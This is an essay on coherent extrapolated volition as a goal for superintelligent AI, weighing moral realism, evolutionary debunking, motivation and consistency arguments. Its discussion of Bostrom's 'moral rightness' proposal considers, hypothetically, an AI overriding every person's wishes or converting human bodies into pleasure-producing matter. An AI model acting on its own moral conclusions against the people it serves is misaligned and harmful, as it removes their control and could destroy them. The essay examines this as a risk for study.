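# Would people be horrified by their own extrapolated values? Moral realism, consistency and coherent extrapolated volition

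## What coherent extrapolated volition proposes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about which goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought better and came closer to their own ideals, and it would act where those wishes agree, rather than follow people's present instructions or a list of moral principles chosen by its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers still contrast their own positions with it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, treats CEV as a historical precursor. People now also use the term more loosely. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki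 entry on an online forum where much of this debate takes place, it often means simply what an idealised version of one person would want, with no AI involved.

The motive was fear of getting morality wrong on the first try. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page by Yudkowsky and others, imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence. If they had written in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and every later generation would have been bound by that choice. They would have done better to direct the machine to follow the ways people change their minds. But a process that can correct the Greeks must also be able to give them answers they would hate, and the same applies to people alive today.

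### Decisions and volitions

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the person helping him knows the diamond is in box B.

Fred's request for box A is his decision. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. He describes the problem with simply handing over box A in four ways: Fred will be disappointed; he will predictably wish he had chosen differently; he wanted the box with the diamond and named box A only because of a bad guess; and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

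All four descriptions point to box B, so the example seems easy, but they describe different things: how happy Fred will be, what he will regret, what he was after, and what he would choose with better information. Suppose a process changes Fred's outlook so thoroughly that he ends up content with something he would have condemned given his earlier aims. He has no regrets, but he has not got what he was after. It is then no longer obvious which description should define "volition".

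Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a benevolent AI to run. Fred would need years of education, new skills, and views on moral questions he cannot yet formulate before he could answer. Versions of Fred who went through that education under slightly different chance events would probably write different AIs, and Yudkowsky doubts that today's Fred would recognise any of them. But today's Fred still has some relevant wishes. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips.

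Extrapolation leads from the original person, the Fred who exists now, to a hypothetical improved Fred, the extrapolated self. The AI would start from a detailed model of Fred's mind, add what it knows about the world, and compute what the improved Fred would want. Yudkowsky points out that calling a process "extrapolation" guarantees nothing, since someone could give that name to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the movement of its leaves. The result depends on which changes to Fred the designers allow.

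### The formula, clause by clause

In the 2004 wording, humanity's CEV is what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Each condition allows a different kind of change.

Knowing more changes factual beliefs. When Fred learns that the diamond is in box B, he asks for box B instead of box A, but he still wants a diamond. Few people would object to this kind of correction. The Arbital page goes much further, since its extrapolated people know everything the AI knows. If there are moral facts, "everything" includes them, and knowing more would correct moral beliefs as well.

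Thinking faster changes the conclusions people draw from what they already know. Yudkowsky's example is a person who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would realise after another week of thought that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. He also includes thinking smarter, for instance with more neurons. Arbital's version of the clause is about considering all the arguments, and its example is someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. So this clause can change people's moral beliefs and the desires based on them.

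When the extrapolation includes our wish to be better people, it starts to change desires directly. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred were reduced, as he hopes, he would repudiate the murder and "be horrified at his earlier self". Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, so Fred's desire about his own desires, the wish not to hate, overrules his desire to kill Steve.

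Fred's case is easy to accept because almost every reader sides with his wish not to hate. The same clause would apply to a man who is ashamed of his pity and wishes he were harder. Arbital describes this direction of change as greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control, but concedes that this leaves open which parts of the self should control which others. In Yudkowsky's story, the improved Fred looks back in horror at the unimproved one, whereas the worry about CEV is that people as they are now would be horrified by their extrapolated values.

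The "grown up farther together" clause brings other people into the extrapolation. People argue with, imitate and shame each other, and Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer. He does not want the AI to consult the person each of us would become after making every decision alone in a padded cell. This clause can change people's beliefs about the facts, their beliefs about right and wrong, their desires, and their desires about their desires. It is also the vaguest of the four, because it requires a judgement about which social influences count, and Yudkowsky leaves that judgement partly to the extrapolated volition itself. Arbital's later list of directions (more knowledge, more arguments, more self-knowledge) includes nothing equivalent.

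The rest of the formula governs how to run the process and use its results. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should keep options open and wait for people to decide. Where wishes conflict, it should hold back. It should count only the desires a person would want it to count. It may rewrite or replace its own procedure if the extrapolated people want that.

### Spread, muddle and distance

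Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability. For example, it may be impossible to say more than that there is a 30% chance you will want a banana tomorrow, because the answer depends on quantum chance, unknown facts, or a calculation too large to carry out. Spread in values can have much bigger effects than spread in appetites. Yudkowsky estimates that a person who has not settled what kind of person to become has left hundreds or millions of later decisions open.

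Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but you would complain indignantly that you had wanted one if you did not get it. No outcome satisfies you, even though your reactions are easy to predict.

Distance combines how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the original person with how firm the steps were that led to it. The person's actual decision is at zero distance. Fred's wish for box B is a short distance away, since he would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. A medium-distance wish would take extended education and argument before it looked obvious in retrospect, and Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of the murder in this range. The original person finds a long-distance wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky's example is a future self that attaches enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive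 today could follow.

Spread, muddle and distance don't measure horror. Yudkowsky describes a long-distance wish as one the original person finds incomprehensible rather than outrageous, and someone who recoils from a result has understood at least part of it. A horrifying wish might lie at medium distance, where the original person would agree with it only after years of schooling. It might also have no spread and no muddle.

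Yudkowsky would permit only short-distance extrapolation between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and too eager to interfere for someone else's good. Yudkowsky thinks an AI calls for different precautions. This exception matters because it allows an AI to act on a wish that the original person does not yet accept.

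### Agreement between people, consistency within a person

The "coherent" in CEV refers to agreement between people. Yudkowsky defines it as strong agreement among many extrapolated selves whose wishes on a matter are neither muddled nor spread out, without strong disagreement from others. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want an AI to keep them from being turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore protect people from being turned into paperclips but not intervene in their choice of toppings. In a remark preserved in the LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky says that an extrapolated volition need not itself be coherent, but that the AI should act only on the parts that are.

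In decision theory, "coherence" usually means the absence of conflict among one person's own judgements and preferences, rather than agreement between people. In an example from Arbital, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so whichever slice they are holding, they would rather have another. Agreeing with other people would not remove this inconsistency, and a group of perfectly consistent people may still agree on nothing.

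In Yudkowsky's scheme, muddle in a person's values weakens both their support for a wish and their opposition to one, while a more settled philosophy strengthens them. Someone with consistent values therefore carries more weight than someone whose values conflict, even if those consistent values are terrible. Arbital does not treat inconsistency in an individual as much of a problem. If someone's preferences among three pizza toppings run in a circle, the AI could let them choose from all three at once, ask what they would request after learning about the circle, or just make sure that the pizza is not poisonous. Most of these options would help the person without making their preferences consistent.

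Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would lead people to agree more, partly because many quarrels rest on mistakes of fact, and partly because hatreds cancel each other out while goodwill adds up. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014), saw a tension here. One reason to think CEV could work is that human minds are very similar compared with all possible minds. But they are much more similar in everyday decisions than in the large ones a superintelligence would have to settle. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may be equally polite at breakfast, and their manners would be hard to predict from their ideologies.

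### A starting process, and for which AI

Yudkowsky intended CEV as an "initial dynamic" rather than a permanent government. The process would first work out what humanity wants, and could then be rewritten or abolished according to the result. Extrapolated humanity might choose a different superintelligence, a legislative procedure, a constitution, or no such system at all, in which case the AI would shut itself down in an orderly way. While writing the essay, Yudkowsky noticed that he had confused this purpose with describing a pleasant world to live in, and he left the confusion in the published text.

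This matters for the worry about horror because the original people might end up living under a replacement for the process their programmers built, or under a later replacement. Yudkowsky admits that the starting process does not by itself rule out terrible choices. He deliberately kept it minimal because anything the programmers add is a guess, and some guesses are hard to remove.

The Arbital page is much more restrictive about when anyone should try this. It reserves CEV for builders who are already extremely confident that they can align an AI, meaning get it to pursue the goal they intend, even a very complicated one. It says that a first AI should have a limited job, and that people might agree in advance to attempt CEV with a second one. Its reasons include that a CEV system would pursue an open-ended mission on its own, that its goal refers back to itself, and that expressions such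 as "know more" or "extrapolate a human" already look complicated and value-laden. Yudkowsky went further in a note he added to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in 2023, writing that CEV was probably not a good thing for humans of present intelligence to attempt at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

Arbital's restriction is a response to engineering disasters, such as an AI that misreads its goal and turns everyone into paperclips. But people could hate their own extrapolated values even if the AI did exactly what its builders meant it to do.

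### Moral realism and anti-realism

Whether such a result would be an error or a discovery depends partly on what moral claims are. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or wants.

Philosophers also use the term for something weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes realists as agreeing that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* entry calls this minimal realism, and calls the view robust realism when it adds that the moral facts are objective. The entry explains objectivity with the example of a diamond worth $1000. Its value depends on us, because it would be worth less if we all thought it was. But it is made of carbon no matter what we think, and we could all be wrong about that. A robust realist believes that the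 wrongness of slavery is also independent of what we think.

Anti-realists deny this. Noncognitivists think that moral judgements are not attempts to state truths. The philosopher A. J. Ayer, for example, held that calling stealing money wrong is much like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think that moral judgements are attempts to state truths but that none succeed, much as an atheist regards claims about God. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think they are like the price of the diamond. An anti-realist may hate slavery as much as anyone, but disagrees with realists about what, if anything, makes it true that slavery is wrong.

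CEV does not require the AI to settle this dispute, because the AI consults what people would want. *Position* (2026), which argues for a fixed floor of requirements such as honesty, criticises CEV for being "volitional all the way down", because a CEV system would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception. Yudkowsky saw the same feature as an advantage. If there were a moral argument that every open-minded human would have to follow on hearing it, the extrapolated selves would hear it and follow it, and the AI would act accordingly, though he did not expect such an argument to exist. But a moral truth that did not change what anyone would want would have no effect on what the AI did.

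A companion page, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, adds to the engineering proposal an account of what "right" means. On this account, a person who asks what is right is asking what their own extrapolated self would conclude. The page compares this to counting apples on a table. A person can miscount them, and a pill that changes the count in their head does not change the number of apples. Similarly, a pill that makes murder seem right does not make it right. The page describes the theory as a form of moral realism, and it is one in the minimal sense, because there is a fact about what is right that a person can get wrong. It is doubtful that the theory meets the robust standard, because the answer is fixed by the mind the speaker actually has, and a speaker who started out with a different mind would be asking about something else.

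### Three questions in one

To ask whether people would be horrified by their own extrapolated values, and whether that would matter, is to ask several things at once:

1. Does extrapolation yield any stable result?
2. Would the original person accept that result?
3. Would acting on it be a mistake?

Stability can fail in several ways. A person's values may have too much spread, or extrapolated people may agree on nothing. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might not want anything in the relevant sense. He also allows that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different final ones, each best by its own standard. Repeated revision adds a further difficulty, which Armstrong (2013) dramatised in seven stages in *Mahatma Armstrong*. *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint.

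Whether the original person would accept a result is a psychological question, and the answer depends on when they are asked. Fred might refuse when he first hears the result and agree after ten years of study. Once he has become his extrapolated self he will presumably agree, but by then his agreement will be a weak check on the result.

Whether an extrapolated result is a mistake is an ethical question. A robust realist can say that either the extrapolated self or the original person is wrong about the moral facts. An anti-realist has to say by whose standards the result counts as a mistake. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that a CEV has no moral authority and that he would have no duty to change his opinions to match it. His Arbital theory, however, identifies what is right with a person's extrapolated volition. The two claims are compatible because the first concerns humanity's combined output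 and the second a single person's idealised judgement. On these views, someone who disagrees with their own extrapolated volition is in a much weaker position than someone who disagrees with humanity's.

People can be horrified by a correct outcome or accept a wrong one. Arbital gives the example of the Greeks building a CEV system, looking at its output before switching it on, and being horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle in the future it describes. Few people now would say that the system had failed. Fred, by contrast, accepts his plan to kill Steve without horror. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the outcome and could only approve it or stop it. That person would have to decide whether going ahead was a mistake, with little to go on except their own reaction.

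## How discovering moral facts could change what a person wants

Suppose Fred, the man who wanted the diamond, has a daughter. He loves her and assumes he owes her more than he owes other people's children. Extrapolation gives him all the facts and a very long time to think, and he concludes that every child has the same claim on him. If his daughter and a stranger's child both need a medicine, and the stranger's child needs it slightly more, the extrapolated Fred wants the stranger's child to have it, which horrifies the original Fred.

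A moral realist can say that the extrapolated Fred has discovered something. This explanation relies on four claims:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes or wants.
2. Better reasoning finds these truths.
3. They are far from what people now believe.
4. Believing them changes what the extrapolated self wants.

If there are no moral truths, Fred may still change his mind about his daughter, but the cause must be ordinary facts, his other values, or the way the extrapolation revises them. If there are moral truths but reasoning does not reach them, his new conviction may be another mistake, which an AI would then act on. If the truths are close to his present convictions, finding them will not shock him much. And if moral beliefs can leave desires untouched, the extrapolated Fred may sincerely believe that the stranger's child should get the medicine and still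 want his daughter to have it. CEV is based on what he wants, so his vote would go to his daughter, and the belief that the original Fred might hate would have no effect.

### Evolution as a reason to expect error

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street gave the best-known reason for thinking that a realist should expect large errors. She starts from judgements that people accept across cultures and periods, such as that we should return good treatment, that altruists deserve praise, and that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. She then considers the opposite judgements. Creatures who thought they owed more to strangers than to their own offspring would have left fewer descendants, so it is unsurprising that hardly anyone thinks this.

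On Street's account, natural selection influenced moral opinions indirectly, without genes dictating them. It shaped simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks, and these tendencies later influenced the judgements of creatures that could reflect. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and females might not hold it against them. Their considered moral opinions would presumably have differed from ours as well. Street offers this history as a hypothesis, and is confident of its outline but sceptical of its details.

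A realist then has to explain how natural selection relates to the moral truths. One option is to say they are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might arrive, but only by luck, and most of our moral judgements would probably be false. The other option is to say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account, but she prefers a simpler explanation, in which selection favoured judgements that linked situations to useful responses. This explanation doesn't require moral truths. Someone who judges that she should help those who have helped her will tend to benefit from the exchange whether or not the judgement is true, just as someone who snatches her hand from a hot surface will avoid a burn.

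Street argues against realism, and she treats the conclusion that most moral judgements are false as too far-fetched to accept. But a convinced realist could accept it. Fred's belief that he owes his daughter more is among the judgements evolution explains best, so he would have a specific reason to distrust it.

The same argument, however, makes it hard to see how Fred could discover the moral facts. Street argues that people can test their moral judgements only against their other moral judgements and the non-moral facts. If evolution has distorted all their moral judgements, the ones they use to correct errors are distorted too. After a million years of thought, Fred would have a more consistent version of the values evolution gave him, but he would be no nearer the truth unless he was lucky.

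So people could make a horrifying discovery only if evolution had badly distorted their moral judgement but left enough of it sound for them to notice. For example, Fred may be right that suffering is bad but wrong that his daughter's suffering matters more, and he could use the first judgement to correct the second. Many arguments for impartiality have roughly this form. But evolution explains the aversion to suffering at least as well as it explains parental love, so Fred needs some other reason to trust the first judgement and give up the second.

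Several realists have replied to Street. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers what follows if a normative claim, such as that pleasure is usually good, is true and what follows if it is false. If it is true, a realist can explain how evolution led people towards the truth, since animals that enjoy what helps them survive will come to value things that really are good. If it is false, a realist can admit that people are badly mistaken. Skarsaune concludes that, either way, the Darwinian dilemma adds nothing to the doubts about moral knowledge that realists already faced.

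*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, gives a third reply. Evolution shaped people's sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something as well as a good reason to act. If Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief, which many philosophers would find absurd. Her argument may therefore prove too much, but this reply doesn't help Fred decide which of his moral convictions to keep.

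These replies help realism more than they help the case for a horrifying discovery. If Artiga is right and evolution tracked moral truth, extrapolated people have a good starting point, but present convictions are also less likely to be wildly wrong. Present convictions may be wildly wrong if evolution did not track moral truth, but then extrapolated people have no obvious way to correct them.

### Would ideal reasoners find the same truths?

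The philosopher Michael Smith once hoped that better reasoning would bring everyone to the same moral conclusions. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argued, roughly, that calling an act right means that all of us would want it done if we were fully rational. On this view, moral facts exist only if all possible reasoners would converge on the same desires if they were fully rational. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, they would agree, but a population that started out wanting something else would agree on that instead, so neither group would have discovered a moral fact.

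Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are stand-ins for Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each tries to reach reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together. Each examines the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up with a morality of duties based on contract. To tell which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would need to know which started from credible premises, and that requires already knowing the moral facts.

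The problem is more serious when a person starts with worse moral judgements. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, points out that someone may begin with great confidence in judgements that most people would consider completely unacceptable, and that the method doesn't ensure they will be dropped. A person could therefore reason well and reach a horrifying conclusion without having discovered any moral facts.

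Smith has since tried another route, which he calls arguing "from below". He starts from the idea of an agent as a being that can learn about the world and satisfy its desires in it, and claims that some agents are better than others by a standard internal to agency. From this he hopes to derive moral requirements that bind every reflective agent, human or not. He thinks earlier arguments of this type, including those of David Gauthier and Gilbert Harman, failed. If his succeeds, it avoids Street's complaint about contaminated tools, because it uses no moral intuitions as premises. It would also be good news for Fred, because Smith ends up with two principles to weigh against each other, one close to familiar moral duties and one concerned with consequences, and neither is obviously alien.

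### From moral belief to desire

Suppose the extrapolated Fred does discover the moral facts. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act right has at least some motivation to do it, while externalists hold that a person can make that judgement and have no motivation to do it.

*The Refined Moral Problem* (Smith 2023) restates the puzzle behind Smith's 1994 book, which is that three attractive ideas seem to conflict. The first is that moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts. The second is that people who judge an act right are, other things being equal, motivated to do it. The third is that motivation requires a desire, which is distinct from a belief. A. J. Ayer responded by denying that moral judgements express beliefs, Philippa Foot by denying that they necessarily motivate, and John McDowell by denying that belief and desire are so separate.

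Smith tries to keep all three. If Fred believes that he would want the stranger's child to have the medicine if he were fully rational, but he does not want it, his belief and desire don't fit together, and rationality requires him to make them fit. An extrapolation that improves his reasoning would presumably remove the mismatch, so on Smith's view a change in moral belief would usually bring a change in desire. But Fred could also remove it by dropping the belief.

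Even if internalism is true, it guarantees only some motivation. The extrapolated Fred might want to help the stranger's child but want to help his daughter more. The result would horrify the original Fred only if the new motive outweighed the old one.

Externalists need a different explanation of why good people usually start to want what they have come to believe is right. Smith argues that they can give only an unattractive one, and his argument depends on a distinction between wanting to do whatever is right and wanting particular good things. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates the distinction with the example of Alice. She may want to help the poor, and believe that this is best, but not be disposed to stop if she learned that something else was better. Philosophers call this wanting to do good *de re*. Or she may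 want to do what is best, whatever it turns out to be, so new moral information would redirect her. This is called wanting to do good *de dicto*.

In Smith's example, an argument about fundamental values convinces someone who intends to vote for a libertarian party that he should vote for the social democrats. If he is good and strong-willed, he will now want to vote for them. Smith thinks an externalist has to explain this change by saying he has a standing desire to do whatever is right. But good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their families and friends. Smith says that someone who cared about these things only because they were right would have made a fetish of morality.

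Externalists dispute this. Lillehammer (1997) denies both that a concern to do whatever is right is a fetish and that caring directly about particular things is always morally better. A father who no longer feels affection for his son may still look after him because he thinks he ought to, and few people would want him to lack that motive. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* argues that a virtuous person can want to do what is right and also care directly about justice. Bosco (2025) questions whether the fetishism charge defeats externalism.

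For CEV, whether people have this motive matters more than whether it is admirable. If externalism is true and Fred simply loves his daughter, a moral discovery may not change what he wants. If he instead wants above all to do whatever is right, he will come to want whatever he discovers to be right, even things that appal him now, so being more conscientious gives him more to fear from moral discovery.

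MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this open-ended motive is common. They think people today mostly like a number of things, including their own power, and want more of them. But an extrapolation might add the motive. CEV is partly defined by what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were, and many people who aren't much moved by the thought of doing right wish they were. Granting that wish could close the gap between moral belief and desire that would otherwise have protected Fred's daughter.

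### What if "right" already refers to the extrapolation?

CEV would follow a moral argument that compelled everyone, but Yudkowsky doubted that one exists. He expected people to answer moral questions "the hard way, by making the decision". He also described a large philosophical mistake he made at sixteen, which led him to think that anyone who wanted a friendly AI needed only to build a very powerful self-improving system and let it run.

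An argument that compelled every human would not prove realism either, because the agreement might reflect a psychology that humans happen to share. Smith makes the same point about a world of pleasure-seekers. And even if there are moral truths, some people might understand the arguments for them perfectly well and not be moved.

Yudkowsky expected large moral changes. He wanted the extrapolation to go far enough to find modern practices that would later horrify people as crimes comparable to slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages, buying mass-manufactured tools and sending children to school. In his examples, later people are horrified when they look back at us, but parents who now send their children to school might also be shocked to learn that their extrapolated selves regarded it as an atrocity.

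If "right" is defined in terms of extrapolated volition, a change in what a person wants can be described as a discovery without any moral facts beyond human minds. Arbital classifies this theory as cognitivist, because moral claims can be true or false, and as naturalist, because it requires no special non-natural properties. It also classifies the theory as externalist, in the unusual sense that a valid moral argument need not be able to persuade every agent. An AI that wants only paperclips could understand every moral argument and keep making paperclips without any error in its reasoning. Someone could accept this about the AI and still believe that human beings who judge an act right are always somewhat motivated to do it.

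If, as the theory holds, "right" refers to the outcome of extrapolating Fred's own way of making decisions, then his extrapolated beliefs about what is right should largely match his extrapolated wishes, and he would rarely believe something is right without wanting it. The paperclip AI can ignore what is right because Fred's word "right" does not refer to anything about the AI's decisions.

Street would reject Arbital's description of the theory as moral realism. She discusses a very similar view, on which a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have it would survive in their own reflective equilibrium. The person can be wrong about their present reasons, but Street still calls the view antirealist because the truth about those reasons depends on attitudes the person would have after reflection. Realists, as she defines them, think Hitler was morally depraved regardless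 of what anyone thinks of him, now or after reflection.

Defenders of the Arbital theory can reply that the pill makes murder seem right without making it right. Street's lion example shows the limit of this reply, because on the same theory, creatures who had evolved like lions and used a word much like "right" would have been referring to something else and would have made no mistake. The disagreement is partly about labels, since Forethought notes that academic philosophers often count even subjectivism, the view that moral truth depends on a person's own preferences, as a "non-robust" form of realism.

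The answer affects more than the label, though, because Street's argument for widespread error does not apply to the Arbital theory. On that theory, evolution helped determine what people were aiming at, so it did not push them away from an independent moral target. The theory also loosely limits how strange the moral truth can be, because its starting point includes things people already value, such as life, health, pleasure and happiness. Arbital rules out the possibility that the right answer is to make as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. Fred can rely on that limit, but the exact balance he now strikes between his daughter's health and other people's might still change.

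G. E. Moore's open question argument gives Fred another way to object. He can read a description of his extrapolated volition and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore took such questions to show that goodness cannot be the same thing as any natural property. Arbital's reply is that two descriptions can refer to the same thing even though it might take a great deal of argument to see this. If so, Fred's sense that the question is open does not show whether the extrapolation has gone wrong.

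### An AI that does what is right

Under CEV, moral truth affects the world only by affecting what people would want. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a "moral rightness" proposal that leaves people's wants out. An AI would be built with the goal of doing what is morally right, and its builders would rely on its superior intelligence to work out what that is. As Haggstrom (2014) explains in a blog post on the book, this is attractive because a superintelligence might succeed at a task that has been too hard for us. The builders would also not have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate or how much agreement to require. If there were no suitable moral truths, the AI could fall back on CEV or shut itself down.

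Motivation no longer provides any protection here, because the AI does what is right whether or not Fred, or anyone else, would come to want it. Bostrom recognises that this might end humanity. If only pleasure had value, the AI might turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Because it must do the best thing, it could not leave even our galaxy to us, though doing so would sacrifice only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure.

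Under his weaker proposal, "moral permissibility", the AI would choose whichever morally permissible action humanity's CEV prefers. This helps if it is sometimes permissible to do less than the best. Most people think that giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable but optional. If giving up our galaxy were also optional, humanity could refuse. But some moral theories, such as a strict form of utilitarianism, permit only the best available action. If such a theory were true, the weaker proposal would require the same sacrifice as the stronger one.

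Morality could also forbid something that people badly want. If Fred's partiality towards his daughter were less than ideal but permissible, the weaker rule could allow it. If it were forbidden, the AI would have to override him even if every extrapolated human took his side, whereas CEV would not.

Some people doubt that it makes sense to know what is right and prefer something else. In *Superintelligence 24*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's moral proposals, one participant asks what excuse anyone could have for not caring about objective morality. Another answers that the idea is incoherent, because if we don't care about the objective thing we have found, it isn't what we meant by morality. This view is close to internalism, and someone who holds it might conclude that an AI presenting a "moral truth" that demands human extinction had answered the wrong question. An externalist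 can accept that the demand is a moral truth and still reject it.

### Widespread, accurate and motivating convergence

CEV needs many people's wishes to agree, so one person's discovery would not be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "widespread, accurate and motivational convergence" for most people with power coming to an accurate view of what makes the future good and being motivated to act on it. The motive is Alice's second one, the desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. They think such convergence is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions, where no early decision has made a very good future impossible.

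They give little weight to the moral agreement that exists today. People with very different ideas of a good life all value health, wealth and freedom, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets everyone pursue their own ideal in detail, a life designed for maximum pleasure may look nothing like a life designed to satisfy preferences. Some agreement also results from pressure. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot will be close together after 10 metres whichever way they go, but they may be far apart after 100 miles.

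If moral realism is true, there is one moral truth for everyone to find. Forethought accepts that this makes shared moral beliefs more likely, but argues that it also makes those beliefs more likely to be far from anything people originally wanted. If internalism is true, people may avoid learning moral facts that would motivate them to act against their own interests, as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If externalism is true, they may learn the facts without being motivated to act on them, like people who agree that they should give to charity but don't.

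MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, without survey evidence, that most people would dismiss open-ended reflection on the good as senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their own idealised self as "an undesirably alien creature". If they are right, many people would be horrified or at least repelled by their extrapolated values and would refuse to follow them. Taking time to explain those values might not help much, because an argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

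But they are mostly discussing people who can choose whether to learn and whether to listen. CEV computes what Fred would want if he knew more, whether or not he chooses to learn it. Unless the extrapolation respects a wish not to know, he can't avoid a motivating moral truth by staying ignorant. CEV could therefore reach moral truths that people would avoid if they were free to, through the same steps that make the result horrifying to them. If externalists are right, knowing more still would not by itself make Fred care.

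If moral realism is false, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a smaller gap between what is right for a person and what that person wants, but much less agreement between people. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want to maximise pleasure and minimise pain, would have to agree on which experiences are best, including ones nobody has ever had, and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Shared human preferences are far too weak to lead them both to the same answers among so many possibilities.

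Their standard is demanding, because they ask whether people's values would converge precisely enough to produce a nearly ideal future. CEV could do something useful with much less agreement, such as a common wish not to be turned into paperclips. But where the details matter, an AI that waits for agreement might find little to act on. Requiring agreement would protect people less if moral realism is true, because they could all discover and come to want the same appalling thing.

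MacAskill and Moorhouse think the process of idealisation is itself a further source of disagreement. People would have to decide how to resolve conflicts among their own preferences, how to weigh intuition against simplicity, how far they are willing to move from their present values, and even whether consistency is worth having. Two people could answer these questions differently and end up with very different values, without either being wrong about any fact.

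## How the demand for consistency changes values

Fred's values could change a great deal even if there were no moral facts to discover. Some of his moral judgements about different cases conflict, though the original Fred may not notice or mind. The extrapolated Fred has had time to compare all his judgements, and on most accounts of ideal reasoning he would give some of them up to make the rest consistent. He could do this without learning anything new about the world, and he would end up without some judgements that the original Fred still holds.

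### Money pumps and expected utility

The usual argument for removing such conflicts is the money pump. In Arbital's example, a woman ordering pizza prefers pineapple to mushrooms, onions to pineapple, and mushrooms to onions. She is about to get a slice with mushrooms and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She then accepts two free swaps, from pineapple to onions and from onions to mushrooms. She ends up with mushrooms again and one penny less, although she wanted every trade. Decision theorists call her strategy dominated because another available strategy (keeping the mushrooms and the penny) was better in one respect she cares about and worse in none.

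Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this. They start from the claim that preferences which break certain rules expose their holder to dominated strategies, and conclude that a good enough reasoner will obey the rules. The rules usually come from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, if and only if they meet four conditions:

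- **Completeness:** for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any probability *p* between 0 and 1. Mixing the same alternative into both options does not reverse the preference.
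- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

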